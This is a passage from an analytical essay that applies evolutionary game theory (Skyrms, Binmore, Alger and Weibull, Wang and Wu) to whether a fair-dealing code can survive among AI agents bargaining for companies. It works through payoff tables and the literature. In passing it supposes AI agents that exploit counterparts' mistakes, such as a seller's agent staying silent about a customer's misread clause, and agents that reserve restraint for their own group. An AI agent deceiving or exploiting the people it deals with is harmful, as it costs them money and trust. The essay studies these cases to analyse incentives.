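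L gains less from the same grid. Suppose the first payoff table applies and everyone copies their highest-earning neighbour. On a straight border, a follower of S has three neighbours who follow L and five who follow S, so it earns 79. A follower of L one row back earns 80, just enough to hold the border in place. But a single follower of S surrounded by L earns 104, and all eight neighbours copy it. Each corner of the resulting block has five neighbours who follow L and earns 89, so the block keeps growing.

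### The dispute over correlation

Skyrms used correlation, the tendency of people with the same strategy to meet each other, to explain how people came to favour equal shares. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) asked what justifies assuming it. Genetic relatedness would produce correlation, but Skyrms wanted an explanation that would also hold for norms that people learn or choose. Children who learn norms from their parents may well deal mostly with others who learned the same ones, but people who choose strategies by their results have no general reason to seek out others who chose the same strategy.

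D'Arms and colleagues considered each of the three strategies. Fair players gain by finding each other, since they get nothing from greedy players. Modest players get their third from anyone, so they have no reason to seek out particular partners. Greedy players do best by avoiding each other, because two of them together get nothing.

They then ran simulations in which each type behaved accordingly. When only the fair players sought each other out, with the same strength of 0.2 as in Skyrms's model, the mix of greedy and modest players became stable again. When the greedy also avoided each other with a strength of 0.2, the set of starting points that led to that mix grew by about 67%. Reducing players' payoffs for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%, since the modest were not penalized.

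A short calculation confirms the direction of these results. If only fair players sort themselves, a rare fair player in the half-greedy, half-modest population earns 1/4 + r/4 on average, so r must exceed 1/3, rather than 1/6, for fair play to spread. If the greedy avoid each other as strongly as the fair seek each other, the rare fair player earns 1/4 at any strength below one half, because the greedy players' greater ability to find victims cancels the fair players' greater ability to find each other.

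This objection seems at least as strong for AI agents as for people. Tools that help followers of L recognise each other may also help followers of S recognise followers of L. A company that wanted to exploit trusting counterparts would pay to know which agents follow L.

Skyrms replied partly by noting that he had called his model only "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation", and he agreed that completing it would require independent reasons to expect correlation. He also proved that his result holds under any sufficiently small change to the equations, including small changes in who meets whom. This answers the worry that the model depends on r being exactly 1/5, but it doesn't address the larger changes that D'Arms and colleagues made. Skyrms conceded that such changes can alter the outcome, as they can in almost any game. He suspected that the mix of greedy and modest players would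 become unstable again at higher levels of sorting. He may be right, because above a strength of one half the greedy players would do so well that they would crowd out the modest players they depend on.

One part of his account doesn't rely on correlation. Once more than 70% of the population demands half, fair division takes over under any process in which the strategy with the largest average share gains followers. Fair players then average at least 0.35, while modest players get 0.33 and greedy players at most 0.2. So the dispute is about how a population reaches fair division, and both sides agree that it will stay there.

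D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that much of life resembles the cake game, in which a referee confiscates the cake if the demands are too high. The nearest equivalents they could think of were cases where the good spoils while people argue over it, or where partners must agree on shares before they can start work. Commercial deals often look like this. In a real deal, though, the parties also choose whether to cooperate honestly. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* combines the two choices in one game, in which players first decide whether to cooperate and then, if both do, bargain over the proceeds. Cooperation and fair division were each more likely in the combined game than in the separate games.

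### Binmore's order of requirements

Binmore thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for the origins of morality. He argues that it makes cooperation as difficult as possible, and that a species whose whole life resembled it would never have become social. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) treats social life as a game that the same people play repeatedly, and he calls a set of shared rules for that game a social contract.

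For Binmore, a social contract must first be stable, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. He then looks among the stable contracts for efficient ones, where no alternative could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Fairness comes last, and people use it to choose among contracts that are both stable and efficient. This is a claim about how norms evolve, and whether a moral theory should adopt the same order is a separate question. Ślepowroński reports in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* that Binmore criticises left-wing philosophies for caring only about efficiency and right-wing ones for caring only about stability.

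Putting stability first rules out less than it might seem to, because repeated games have a huge number of Nash equilibria. Several game theorists discovered this independently in the early 1950s, and the result became known as the folk theorem. According to the theorem, if players care enough about the future, any outcome that they all prefer to having no cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

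The L and S example shows how this works. Suppose two companies deal with each other repeatedly, and after each deal there is a chance d that there will be another. Each agent follows L but switches permanently to S if the other side ever uses S. Keeping to L earns 10 per deal. An agent that uses S gets 13 once and 8 in every later deal. Since the expected number of deals is 1/(1 − d), the totals are:

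Keeping to L: 10/(1 − d)

Switching to S: 13 + 8d/(1 − d)

L pays better when d is above 3/5. This is the same threshold as before because a company that uses S from the start meets retaliation, on average, in a share d of its deals, so repetition creates an assortment of d. Skyrms points out that, in general, repeated play sustains cooperation by correlating cooperation with cooperation. He also notes that repetition leaves universal defection stable. If d is 4/5, two companies can expect five deals, and the retaliating version of L grows only if more than 37.5% of companies follow it.

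The folk theorem also supports many arrangements other than L. For example, one company could exploit the other in one deal out of every three, with both following L in the rest. The first would average 11 and the second about 8.3. Both would get more than the 8 they get under mutual S, so sufficiently patient companies can sustain this arrangement indefinitely by threatening to retaliate. It is also efficient, since no mix of the outcomes in the table gives the second company more without giving the first less. Because this arrangement and L are both stable and efficient, some other factor must favor L if it is to prevail.

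### Fairness as a way to choose

Binmore believes that a sense of fairness evolved as a way to make this choice. He has in mind small, everyday matters, such as who goes through a door first or how to share a dish that's in short supply. People settle most of these without discussion because they share a sense of what is fair.

Binmore bases his account of our sense of fairness on John Rawls, who asked people to choose the rules of society as if they didn't know which position in it they would occupy. Rawls called this the original position, and Binmore thinks people use a rough version of it daily without noticing. He suggests that this habit began with food-sharing in families. A hunter who doesn't know whether tomorrow's hunt will succeed has good reason to agree to share. He has to imagine himself both with and without food, much as someone in the original position has to imagine being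 in different positions in society.

Ślepowroński illustrates the choice with one of Binmore's examples. Adam and Eve want to meet and can choose among ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places show the differences best.

| Place | Adam | Eve | Adam's gain from meeting | Eve's gain from meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
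| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |

Place 8 is the utilitarian choice because it has the largest total. Place 6 is the egalitarian choice because it gives each the same gain. Two equally powerful and rational bargainers who ignored fairness would end up at place 7, because it has the largest product of the two gains.

Suppose Adam and Eve choose in the original position, with an equal chance of turning out to be either person. Each would want the highest average payoff, which is 29 at place 8. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with this argument. Binmore accepts the reasoning but objects that the agreement may not last. Once Eve knows that she is Eve, she sees that the agreement gives her 16 when she could have had 24. If nobody can hold her to it, she may refuse and ask to choose again.

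Rawls and Harsanyi both assumed that people would keep to whatever they agreed in the original position. Binmore calls this wishful thinking. He assumes people will cheat on a procedure whenever they can, so only a procedure that gives nobody a reason to cheat will last. Under this assumption, his analysis leads to equal gains. With an outside enforcer, such as a benign leader or strong pressure from peers, people could instead commit themselves to the utilitarian outcome.

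The two outcomes coincide when the parties are in similar positions, as in the L and S example, where each agent was as likely to make a mistake as to spot one. They differ when only one side gives. Suppose a large supplier never makes mistakes and its small customers often do. If the supplier exploits a mistake, it earns 13 and the customer earns 5. If it points the mistake out, each earns 10. L requires the supplier to point it out, since the total rises from 18 to 20. But the supplier would lose 3 in every deal and get nothing back, and no threat from the customer could make up for that, because the supplier already gets 13 without cooperation.

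Without an enforcer, Binmore's theory favours an arrangement where the customer pays for honesty. If the supplier corrects mistakes and charges 4 for the service, it earns 14 and the customer earns 6, so each gains 1. A code that tells the supplier to correct mistakes for free also gets them corrected, but it needs a court or regulator to enforce it. L might need one too whenever its limits fall mainly on one kind of principal.

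It is sometimes hard to tell whether a pressure comes from an outside enforcer. Binmore describes foraging societies that share meat very equally, where people hide food if they think they can get away with it and share mainly because others will punish them if they don't. That looks like peer pressure, which he elsewhere counts as enforcement strong enough for utilitarian norms. The same ambiguity arises in an industry where companies shun agents with a bad record. To any two companies, the rest of the industry could be an enforcer, but the other companies are also players in the game and need their own reasons to shun.

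Equal gains don't have to mean equal amounts, either, because the shares depend on how much weight a society gives each person's gains. Binmore expects these weights to drift until the fair outcome matches the one that hard bargaining would produce, given the balance of power. In the meeting example, people would come to regard place 7 as fair by weighting Adam's and Eve's gains in the ratio 3 to 2.

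### Competition between societies

If fairness selects among arrangements that already exist, we still need to explain why a society would have an efficient one. Binmore claims that societies with more efficient stable arrangements displace those with less efficient ones. Biologists are suspicious of claims that a trait spreads because it benefits the group, since selfish individuals usually do better within each group. Binmore's claim avoids this problem because it compares only arrangements that are already stable.

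In the L and S example, suppose that each society grows in proportion to its members' average payoff, so that the growth factors of L and S societies are in the ratio 10 to 8. The ratio of L societies to S societies then rises by 25% each period. If L societies start at 1% of the total, they make up 99% after about 41 periods.

If one follower of S enters a society of L without distrust or repeated dealing, followers of S multiply 30% faster than followers of L at first, and nearly 60% faster by the time L is almost gone. S grows faster inside the society than the society grows relative to its competitors. If distrust has made L stable, a lone follower of S earns less than followers of L and disappears, so the society keeps its advantage over others.

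Skyrms describes an older model in which competition between groups does support a code that is unstable within each group. Mice settle in haystacks and breed there for several generations, and cooperators lose ground to defectors in every mixed haystack. In spring the farmers tear down the haystacks, and the mice scatter and start again. Cooperators can still come out ahead because haystacks founded only by cooperators produce so many more mice. The model relies on this regular reshuffling, and Skyrms notes that it again has two stable states. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of the reshuffling, unless companies periodically drop all their suppliers and form new groups.

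Even among stable arrangements, competition may be slow to favor the better one, or may fail to. According to Ślepowroński, Binmore accepts that social evolution can lead to inefficient equilibria, and that a society may stay in an old equilibrium after new technology has made better ones possible. This is part of his argument for fairness, which he thinks can move people to a better equilibrium more quickly.

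### Can the theory support reform?

Binmore wants people to use the original position deliberately, for large social questions as well as small ones. For the sake of argument, Ślepowroński accepts Binmore's account of how fairness evolved, but contends that it undercuts this proposal.

Binmore repeatedly warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies, and he explains odd behaviour in laboratory experiments as people applying fairness outside the setting where it evolved. Extending fairness from who washes the dishes to how a country shares its income is a much bigger change of setting than that. The foragers in his examples mostly eat their catch within a few days, and a norm of immediate sharing might discourage the saving and investment that richer societies need.

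Ślepowroński's other objection is that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating. Hierarchies and markets also settle who gets what, often among far more people than any sense of fairness could cover. Market prices coordinate strangers who never imagine themselves in each other's place. So someone who accepts Binmore's history could reasonably conclude that fairness should stay in the small settings it suits. Ślepowroński would use it alongside other mechanisms and give none of them priority.

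The objection weakens any hope that a shared sense of fairness will lead companies to L, because a market where AI agents close thousands of deals a day between strangers is very unlike a foraging band. It doesn't affect the folk theorem or the argument about enforcement. Ślepowroński's reading also raises a problem for anyone who wants an impartial code. If the weights behind fairness follow bargaining power, whatever fairness selects will tend to favour the strong, but L is supposed to protect everyone, including principals whose agents bargain badly.

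### Drift, and a use for cheats

Skyrms's and Binmore's accounts of cooperation through repeated dealing share a weakness. The gentler code in the first section, which tolerates cheats, could spread by chance, or drift, while nobody cheated. In *Partial Compliance* (2007), the philosopher Magnus Jiborn finds the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people who always cooperate can become common enough for defectors to exploit them.

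Universal defection can't last either, according to Jiborn. When everyone defects, a cautious strategy that defects first and then copies its partner does exactly as well as permanent defection, so it can also spread by drift. Once it is common enough, people who open with cooperation can start to do better. He expects the population to swing back and forth.

Jiborn's remedy is a small, steady supply of defectors. In a large population there may always be some people trying out defection, either by mistake or to see whether they gain by it. They do worse than the rest and soon give up, but others take their place. People who cooperate with everybody keep losing to them, while those who retaliate lose only once to each. Retaliators therefore earn strictly more, and drift no longer favours unconditional cooperation. He concludes that a community should punish defectors without making experiments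 with defection too rare.

He also sketches a version in which people never meet the same partner twice and rely on reputation, but can sometimes cheat unseen. He argues that some cheating gives everyone a reason to remain vigilant. He presents the paper as a rough draft and says that the outcome depends on how fast experiments occur compared with how fast people abandon losing strategies, and that settling it would require simulation.

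The argument requires that vigilance benefit the vigilant, which it didn't in the earlier example of distrust. There, wary followers of L reduced S's payoff by 4 in each deal but still earned only 5 themselves, the same as gentle followers. Suppose that being wary also saves them 2 of the 5 that S would take, but that checking lowers their own payoff by 0.1 in every deal. Wary followers then do better than gentle ones when more than 5% of counterparts follow S. Below that share, checking isn't worthwhile, and the gentle gain ground. When the gentle reach about a quarter of the population, there is too little distrust to hold S back, and it begins to spread.

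So L can have too few enemies. Rule consequentialists usually assume that about 10% of people won't accept the best code, and by Jiborn's argument those people might help keep the other 90% careful. A marketplace for AI agents could perhaps get the same effect more cheaply by staging deals to test whether agents check for cheating, as long as agents that fail the test lose something.

### What each author would look for

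Skyrms and Binmore agree that believing in L would not be enough to preserve it, because people will copy S if it earns more. They differ in what they would examine first.

On Skyrms's account, L can survive even in one-off deals, and without anyone detecting cheating, as long as its followers meet each other often enough. This might happen if companies copy the agents that their regular trading partners use, so that L and S end up in different parts of the market. But as D'Arms and colleagues found, followers of S have a reason to go where the followers of L are, which weakens this account.

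Binmore would ask whether L is an equilibrium among parties who expect to meet again and can see how the other side behaved. If it isn't, he would expect it to fail unless a court or regulator enforces it. If it is, he would still regard it as one of a great many equilibria and look for a reason for people to settle on it. In the case of the seller's agent that kept quiet about a misread clause, the risk of losing the customer's future business is a deterrent only if the customer finds out what happened. If the customer puts the loss down to bad luck with the delivery, repeated dealing doesn't deter the agent, and the only other protection in Binmore's theory is enforcement.

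## Theorems for codes that others cannot see

Skyrms's correlated encounters can protect L even when nobody detects cheating, but his calculation compared only a few fixed ways of acting. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proved a more general result, in which almost any set of values can compete and nobody can see anyone else's.

### From conduct to values

In most of the models so far, each agent follows its code by instinct. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that if people did this, nature would have to supply a ready-made strategy for each of the many kinds of interaction in a human life. People seem instead to understand their situation and choose the option they prefer.

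Economists have therefore modeled evolution as acting on preferences instead of directly on behavior. Individuals inherit or copy preferences, which determine their actions, and the material payoffs from those actions determine which preferences spread. People can prefer actions that lower their material payoff. Someone who hates cheating may be happy to have lost a sale by being honest, but only the lost sale affects whether others copy them.

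This describes AI agents better than a list of fixed moves does. A developer can't write a rule for every clause in every contract, so it trains an agent to care about certain things and leaves the agent to work out what to do. The agent might care only about its principal's results, about both sides' combined results, or about being even-handed. Companies will copy the agent if its principals do well.

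Several economists had already shown that pure self-interest wins if meetings are random and preferences are hidden. For an agent, pure self-interest means caring only about the payoff to its principal. Alger and Weibull asked what happens when meetings aren't random.

### The model and the theorem

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2013) models a very large population whose members meet in pairs and choose from the same set of actions. The material payoff to someone who chooses x when the other side chooses y is π(x, y). Nearly everyone has the same preferences, and a few "mutants" have different ones. Nobody can see the other side's preferences, but everyone knows how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it. In equilibrium, each type does what is best by its own preferences, given those odds. A type is evolutionarily stable against another if it earns a strictly higher material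 payoff in every such equilibrium once the other type is rare enough.

Alger and Weibull measure assortment as Skyrms does, and they call its value when mutants are extremely rare the index of assortativity, r. Because ordinary members almost never meet mutants this rare, r is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant.

The theorem picks out one family of preferences, which they call homo moralis. Its members maximise

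u(x, y) = (1 − k) π(x, y) + k π(x, x)

The first term contains the agent's actual payoff, and the second contains the payoff it would get if the other side acted the same way. The weight k, which runs from 0 to 1, is the degree of morality. An agent is purely selfish at k = 0, while at k = 1 it considers only what would happen if both sides acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call this last type homo kantiensis, after Kant's instruction to act only on principles that one could will as universal law.

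According to the theorem, the stable degree of morality, k, equals the assortment, r. A type with k = r resists every type that would act differently when rare, if it has a single best reply to its own conduct. A type that settles on a different single way of acting can be invaded, as long as the possible mutants include one committed to each available action.

The proof rests on a coincidence between two formulas. Suppose ordinary members choose x*. A rare mutant that chooses y meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member otherwise, so its average payoff is

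(1 − r) π(y, x*) + r π(y, y)

This is what homo moralis with k = r maximises when the other side chooses x*. Ordinary members have already chosen x* by that standard, so no mutant can do better. Alger and Weibull describe them as pre-empting mutants. If ordinary members maximise something else and so act differently, some other action does better by this formula, and a mutant committed to that action will spread.

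### How hard to press a client's case

Suppose two agents represent opposing clients. Let x be how hard one agent presses its client's case and y how hard the other side presses. The client's payoff is

6x − x² − 4y

The first unit of effort helps the client a lot, but later units help less, and too much effort backfires. The other side loses 4 for every unit of pressing.

If both agents press equally hard, each client gets 2x − x². This is highest at x = 1, where each client gets 1. If neither agent presses at all, each client gets 0, so the best code for everyone includes some loyalty. Under L, an agent presses until its client's gain from further effort would no longer exceed the other side's loss. A purely selfish agent presses until further effort would gain its client nothing, at x = 3. If both agents do this, each client gets −3.

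Homo moralis with weight k presses at 3 − 2k, so the theorem gives a stable level of 3 − 2r.

| Assortment | Stable level of pressing | Payoff when everyone presses at that level | Lead of the best-placed mutant over a population pressing at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | −1.56 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

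At an assortment of one half, the stable level leaves clients no better off than they would be without advocates. At lower assortment, it leaves them worse off.

Pure selfishness is therefore unstable under any assortment above zero. If everyone presses at 3, an agent that presses slightly less hard loses almost nothing, because the selfish payoff is flat at its maximum. But it sometimes meets another agent like itself, and then its client avoids a loss of 4 for each unit the other agent holds back. The fully universalising type is also unstable unless assortment is complete. If everyone presses at 1, an agent that presses slightly harder gains nearly 4 per unit for its client, and its client loses 4 per unit only when the other agent does the same.

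Assortment can keep out a flagrant violation of L but still let in a mild one. At an assortment of 0.6, an agent that presses at 3 among agents that press at 1 earns 0.8 less than they do, because it too often meets others that press at 3. An agent that presses at 1.8 earns 0.64 more than they do. The earlier comparison of L with S did not show this because S was the only alternative to L.

How far L can slip depends on whether the choice is a matter of degree. Alger and Weibull analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a defector gets 7 against a cooperator, who gets 2. Selfish agents defect, and so does the stable type when assortment is at most 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the stable type cooperates some of the time, and above 2/3 it always does. The same formula, applied to the first payoff table for L and S, gives an abrupt switch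 from S to L at 3/5, the threshold in Skyrms's calculation. So L can be quite safe without complete assortment if the only alternative is a large violation. But how hard to bargain and how much to disclose are matters of degree, and there L's limit will slip at least a little.

The stable k doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Alger and Weibull conclude that paying people to do the right thing, or charging them for doing wrong, would change their conduct but wouldn't erode their morality, as long as the same people keep meeting. In the advocacy example, if an agent's client must pay a public fine of t for each unit of pressing, the stable level of pressing becomes 3 − 2r − t/2. Reducing it to 1 takes a fine of 4 when meetings are random, which is the full cost to the other side, but a fine of only 2 when assortment is one half. Assortment therefore reduces the fine needed.

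### A counterexample

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a case where the theorem fails as stated. Two agents put effort into a joint task. The benefit depends on both efforts, though more on the larger one, and each agent's payoff is its benefit minus the square of its own effort. With an assortment of one half, homo moralis puts in 1.5 and gets a payoff of 3.75. The mutant, which likes efforts of 1.45 and 1.55 equally and picks between them with a coin toss, gets a slightly higher payoff of 3.75124.

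Against ordinary members, the coin-tossers do about as well as ordinary members do against each other. Their advantage comes from meeting one another. Half the time they choose different efforts, and they then do slightly better than if they had chosen the same, because the larger effort matters more. Homo moralis misses this gain because it imagines the other side doing what it does, down to the result of the coin toss.

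The mutant's lead is about 0.03% of the payoff, too small to detect in any real comparison between agents. But even a tiny exception disproves a theorem, and Akdeniz and colleagues traced the error to a step in the proof that assumes every type has concave preferences. An agent with concave preferences can't favour two separate levels of effort over everything in between, as the coin-tosser does. Admitting only mutants whose preferences are concave in the relevant equilibria repairs the theorem. Trained AI agents may not have concave preferences, so the repaired theorem may cover fewer of their possible rivals.

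The theorem does not cover mutants that behave like ordinary members when they are extremely rare, either. Akdeniz and colleagues built one that behaves differently as soon as its share is above zero. In a game where the smaller of two efforts counts, its payoff can exceed that of homo moralis by a quarter of the square of its share. That is only 0.0025 at a share of 10%, but the mutant has an advantage however rare it is.

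None of this changes the result in the advocacy example, where the harm from pressing doesn't depend on how hard the other side presses, so varying one's effort brings no benefit. A mutant always earns less than agents who press at 3 − 2r, by the average squared distance between its level and theirs. This holds whatever the mutant's share of the population, and whether or not it randomizes, provided that assortment stays constant.

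### Why ordinary altruists can do better

In this literature, an altruist maximises its own payoff plus some fraction of the other side's. In the advocacy example, an altruist that gives the other client a weight of r also presses at 3 − 2r, so it behaves like homo moralis with k = r. The two can behave differently when the value of one side's action depends on what the other side does.

Alger and Weibull give an example suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two people each choose A or B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses A. A selfish visitor chooses B, since 1 is better than nothing, and an altruistic visitor also chooses B. Homo kantiensis tosses a coin, because that would be the best plan if both people had to follow the same one. The host then gets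 nothing half the time, and so would rather meet the selfish visitor.

Akdeniz and colleagues found that this kind of waste can also make homo moralis unstable. Suppose two agents each choose an effort, only the larger effort counts, and each agent's payoff is four times the larger effort minus the square of its own. At an assortment of one half, homo moralis chooses efforts uniformly between 1 and 2 and earns about 4.33, while a mutant that picks 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability earns 4.75. Altruists who give the other side a weight of one half spread their efforts between 0 and 3 and earn 5, but a mutant with a fixed effort earns at most 4.5 against them.

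The gap is similar if a signal assigns one agent a hard role and the other an easy one. A homo moralis agent in the easy role still puts in an effort of 1, which is wasted, while an altruist puts in nothing. Altruists invade a population of homo moralis, earning 6.5 while homo moralis earns 5.5, but homo moralis can't invade a population of altruists, since it would earn 6.5 while they earned 7.5.

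This is the problem of Goodin's crowded beach, where it would be a mistake for everyone to swim out to rescue the same person. Each person would do better to ask what would happen if everybody followed the rule "swim if you are the lifeguard". Alger and Weibull likewise have a strategy specify what to do in each role. An agent that universalised such strategies would choose the same efforts as the altruists in the example with the signal. A moral code's rules should therefore specify who does what, and agents should universalise the whole rule rather than the single act.

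Altruists aren't always more stable, though. When the smaller effort determines the result, as on a team that can go no faster than its slowest member, altruists with a weight of one half can settle at any common effort from 0 to 3. Mutants can invade if that effort is below 1 or above 2. Homo moralis settles only at efforts between 1 and 2.

### Where assortment could come from

Alger and Weibull's clearest case is siblings. If each child takes its values from one of its parents at random, a child with rare values has a one-half chance of sharing them with a given sibling, so assortment is one half. For half-siblings it is one quarter.

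Unrelated people can also end up meeting their own kind. Suppose a new value first appears in one group of n members, and an average of m of them adopt it. If members find their partners within the group with probability q, assortment is

q (m − 1) / (n − 1)

Alger and Weibull illustrate this with business graduates. In a class of 100, a teacher's new material on ethics influences 40 students, and half of all graduates go into partnership with a classmate. Assortment is then about 0.2. In the advocacy example, that gives a stable level of 2.6, much closer to selfishness than to L.

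The same formula applies to AI agents. Suppose a new code starts in a trade association, where 40 of the 100 members adopt it and members make 30% of their deals with each other. Assortment is then about 0.12, and the stable level of pressing is about 2.76. Raising assortment to one half would take something like 90 adopters and 55% of deals inside the group. Copying among regular trading partners could also raise assortment.

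Size alone doesn't create assortment. If a developer's agents have 30% of the market and meetings are random, its agents and everyone else's meet its agents equally often, so assortment is zero. Market share matters only through its effect on the developer's own decision, as in the earlier example. A developer with share s that wanted the best result for its own users would set their agents to press at 3 − 2s, while copying the best performer would still favour 3.

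In a small population, the spite that Schaffer described makes the outcome worse. Among five agents that deal equally with one another, the stable level rises to 3.5, and each client gets −5.25.

Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extended the theorem from pairs to groups of any size. The stable type considers what would happen if one, two or more of the others acted as it does, and weights each case by the chance that a rare mutant finds that many of its own kind in the group. Selfishness still fails if a mutant has any chance of meeting its own kind. They attribute assortment to people dealing mostly with those near them and new values spreading mostly to those near where they began. "Near" can refer to language, culture or class as well as distance.

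But if companies also compete mainly with their neighbours, this source of assortment may do little good. Followers of L who trade with each other all earn more, but a cluster of L gains nothing from outperforming a distant cluster of S if each company compares its agent only with those of its trading partners. Inside the cluster, an agent that presses a little harder still looks best. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that if competition is as assorted as the interactions themselves, only selfishness evolves. L therefore needs companies to trade locally but compare results across the whole market. A public ranking of agents by their average results over many deals might help with the comparison.

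Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain human morality. People behave morally towards strangers, with whom they have little or no assortment, and they are unusually good at working out what others want. Cultural differences between human groups are larger than genetic ones, so some assortment through learning is possible. But if human restraint towards strangers has another source, AI agents that compete only on results may not show the same restraint.

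The theorem also does not imply that an agent will be equally moral in all its dealings. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in the market, because assortment differs between the two. Their result covers unequal roles only if everyone is equally likely to occupy each role, so it does not cover the small customers in the earlier example, who often make mistakes when dealing with a supplier that never does.

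The same thing happens between groups when people can recognise each other's group but not each other's values. When a new value starts in one group, the people who hold it never encounter it in outsiders, so the stable degree of morality towards outsiders is zero. In the trade association, members would press at about 2.2 against each other and at 3 against everyone else. An AI agent's code may be hard to inspect, but its developer or its client's industry is often obvious, so agents can still reserve their restraint for their own group.

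## Theorems for codes that others can see or choose partners by

Alger and Weibull's theorem covers agents whose values nobody can see. But a developer could publish its agents' moral code, and companies could then use it to decide how to treat an agent or whether to deal with it at all. Both uses change which codes survive.

### What visibility does

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies people who meet at random in pairs. Preferences spread by material success, as in Alger and Weibull's model, but each person may see the other's preferences always, never, or some of the time. When preferences are always visible, only an efficient outcome can be stable. An outcome is efficient, roughly, if the two people couldn't both do better by acting alike in some other way. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium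 (one where anybody who switches alone does worse) is stable.

The first payoff table for L and S shows why. Suppose everyone follows S and earns 8, and then a few newcomers arrive who follow S with everyone else but L with each other. They earn 8 from followers of S, as everyone else does, and 10 from each other, so they spread however rare they are. Once they are common, a lone follower of S still earns only 8. If codes are hidden, the newcomers can't recognize each other, and S is stable.

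Visibility makes just as much difference in the advocacy example. With hidden values and random meetings, agents end up pressing at 3 and each client gets −3. If agents can see each other's values, then even without assortment, newcomers can press at 3 against everyone else and at 1 against each other, so their clients get 1 when newcomers meet.

The newcomers succeed because they treat different counterparts differently. If an agent promises L to everybody in its published code, a follower of S who reads the code learns only that taking the extra 3 is safe. To protect L, a published code would have to describe how the agent responds to other codes. The description would also have to match what the agent does in the current deal, including under any instructions the customer has added.

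Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose followers of L identify a follower of S in a fraction q of their deals with one, switch to S in those deals, and use L in all others. A follower of S then earns 13 − 5q on average, so L is ahead when q is above 3/5. A more cautious code uses L only when both agents have identified each other as followers of that code. It beats S at any q above zero, but its followers earn only 8 + 2q from each other. When q is 0.3, they earn 8.6, so they lose most of the benefit of L.

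How much the evidence reveals matters as well as how often people receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium can become unstable even if people seldom get a signal of each other's preferences, as long as the signal reveals them fully. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium stays stable, however often people receive it. A code of conduct on a developer's website is probably like Pardo's case, since a developer whose agents follow S can post the same document. An inspection of the deployed agent by someone both sides trust would be closer to full revelation, even if inspections were rare. An agent's track record falls between the two, and Pardo's result doesn't settle how much it would help.

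### Choosing partners

So far companies could see a code but had to deal with whomever they met. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) lets people choose their partners. Members of a large population pair up, and each pair agrees on how to act, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who takes which role. An outcome is stable if nobody wants to break their agreement and no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Preferences therefore determine who deals with whom as well as how they act.

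In one example, a pair's total payoff is highest when the two take different roles, one worth 2 and the other 8. If both take the better role, each gets 3. Two selfish agents end up with 3 each, because an agent in the worse role could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching.

An efficient agent, in Wang and Wu's terms, cares only about the pair's total, not how it is divided. They note that this fits utilitarianism, which gives both payoffs equal weight. Efficient agents easily reach the total of 10, but they will take the role that pays 2 in every deal and see no reason to leave. Suppose half the population is efficient and half belongs to a more self-interested type that also protects the total. If half of each type deals with the other type, with the efficient agent getting 2 and the rival 8, then the efficient agents average 3.5 and their rivals 6.5.

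Wang and Wu identify two types that avoid both problems. A "morally constrained selfish" agent wants the pair's total to be as high as possible and, among the ways of achieving that, prefers the one that gives it the most. A "parochial efficient" agent also wants the highest total, but only when dealing with its own type. It gets no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else, whatever the terms.

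The table shows which types never earn less on average than a rival type, whatever the game, the rival, the mix of the two, or the stable outcome they reach.

| Type | What the agent wants | Codes visible | Codes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | No | No |
| Efficient | The pair's total | No | No |
| Morally constrained selfish | Its own payoff, provided the total is as high as possible | Yes | No |
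| Parochial efficient | The pair's total, with its own type only | Yes | Yes |

The morally constrained selfish type is the closest in this literature to L. Its members pursue their own side's advantage within a limit that serves both sides. L's limit also protects third parties, whom the model leaves out. When codes are visible, two such agents who are stuck with payoffs of 2 can find each other, toss a coin for the roles and average 5 each. No pair can earn more than 10 in total, so if these agents can always secure 5, no other type can average more.

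The parochial efficient type also averages 5. Its members deal only with each other and always reach the total of 10, so although some may do badly, others gain what they lose.

Adding some concern for the other side to self-interest doesn't work as well. In the same game, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.1 values the worse role at 2.8 and switching at 3.3, so two such agents get only 3 each. A larger weight would solve the problem here, but Wang and Wu show that for every weight between zero and one there is a game in which a type with that weight does worse than some rival. The morally constrained selfish type succeeds because it ranks the two aims instead of trading them off.

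When codes are visible, the efficient type does at least as well as any rival in games where the best joint result gives both sides the same payoff. The first payoff table is such a game, since the highest total is 20 and each side gets 10. So purely impartial agents could do as well as their rivals in deals like the packaging sale. They are vulnerable where doing what is best for the pair regularly leaves one side with less.

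### Why the limited code fails when codes are hidden

In the hidden version of the model, each agent has a public label that shows only how likely it is to be of each type. An agent that wants to leave a bad partner for someone of its own type must consider that others with the same label may accept the offer and then behave badly.

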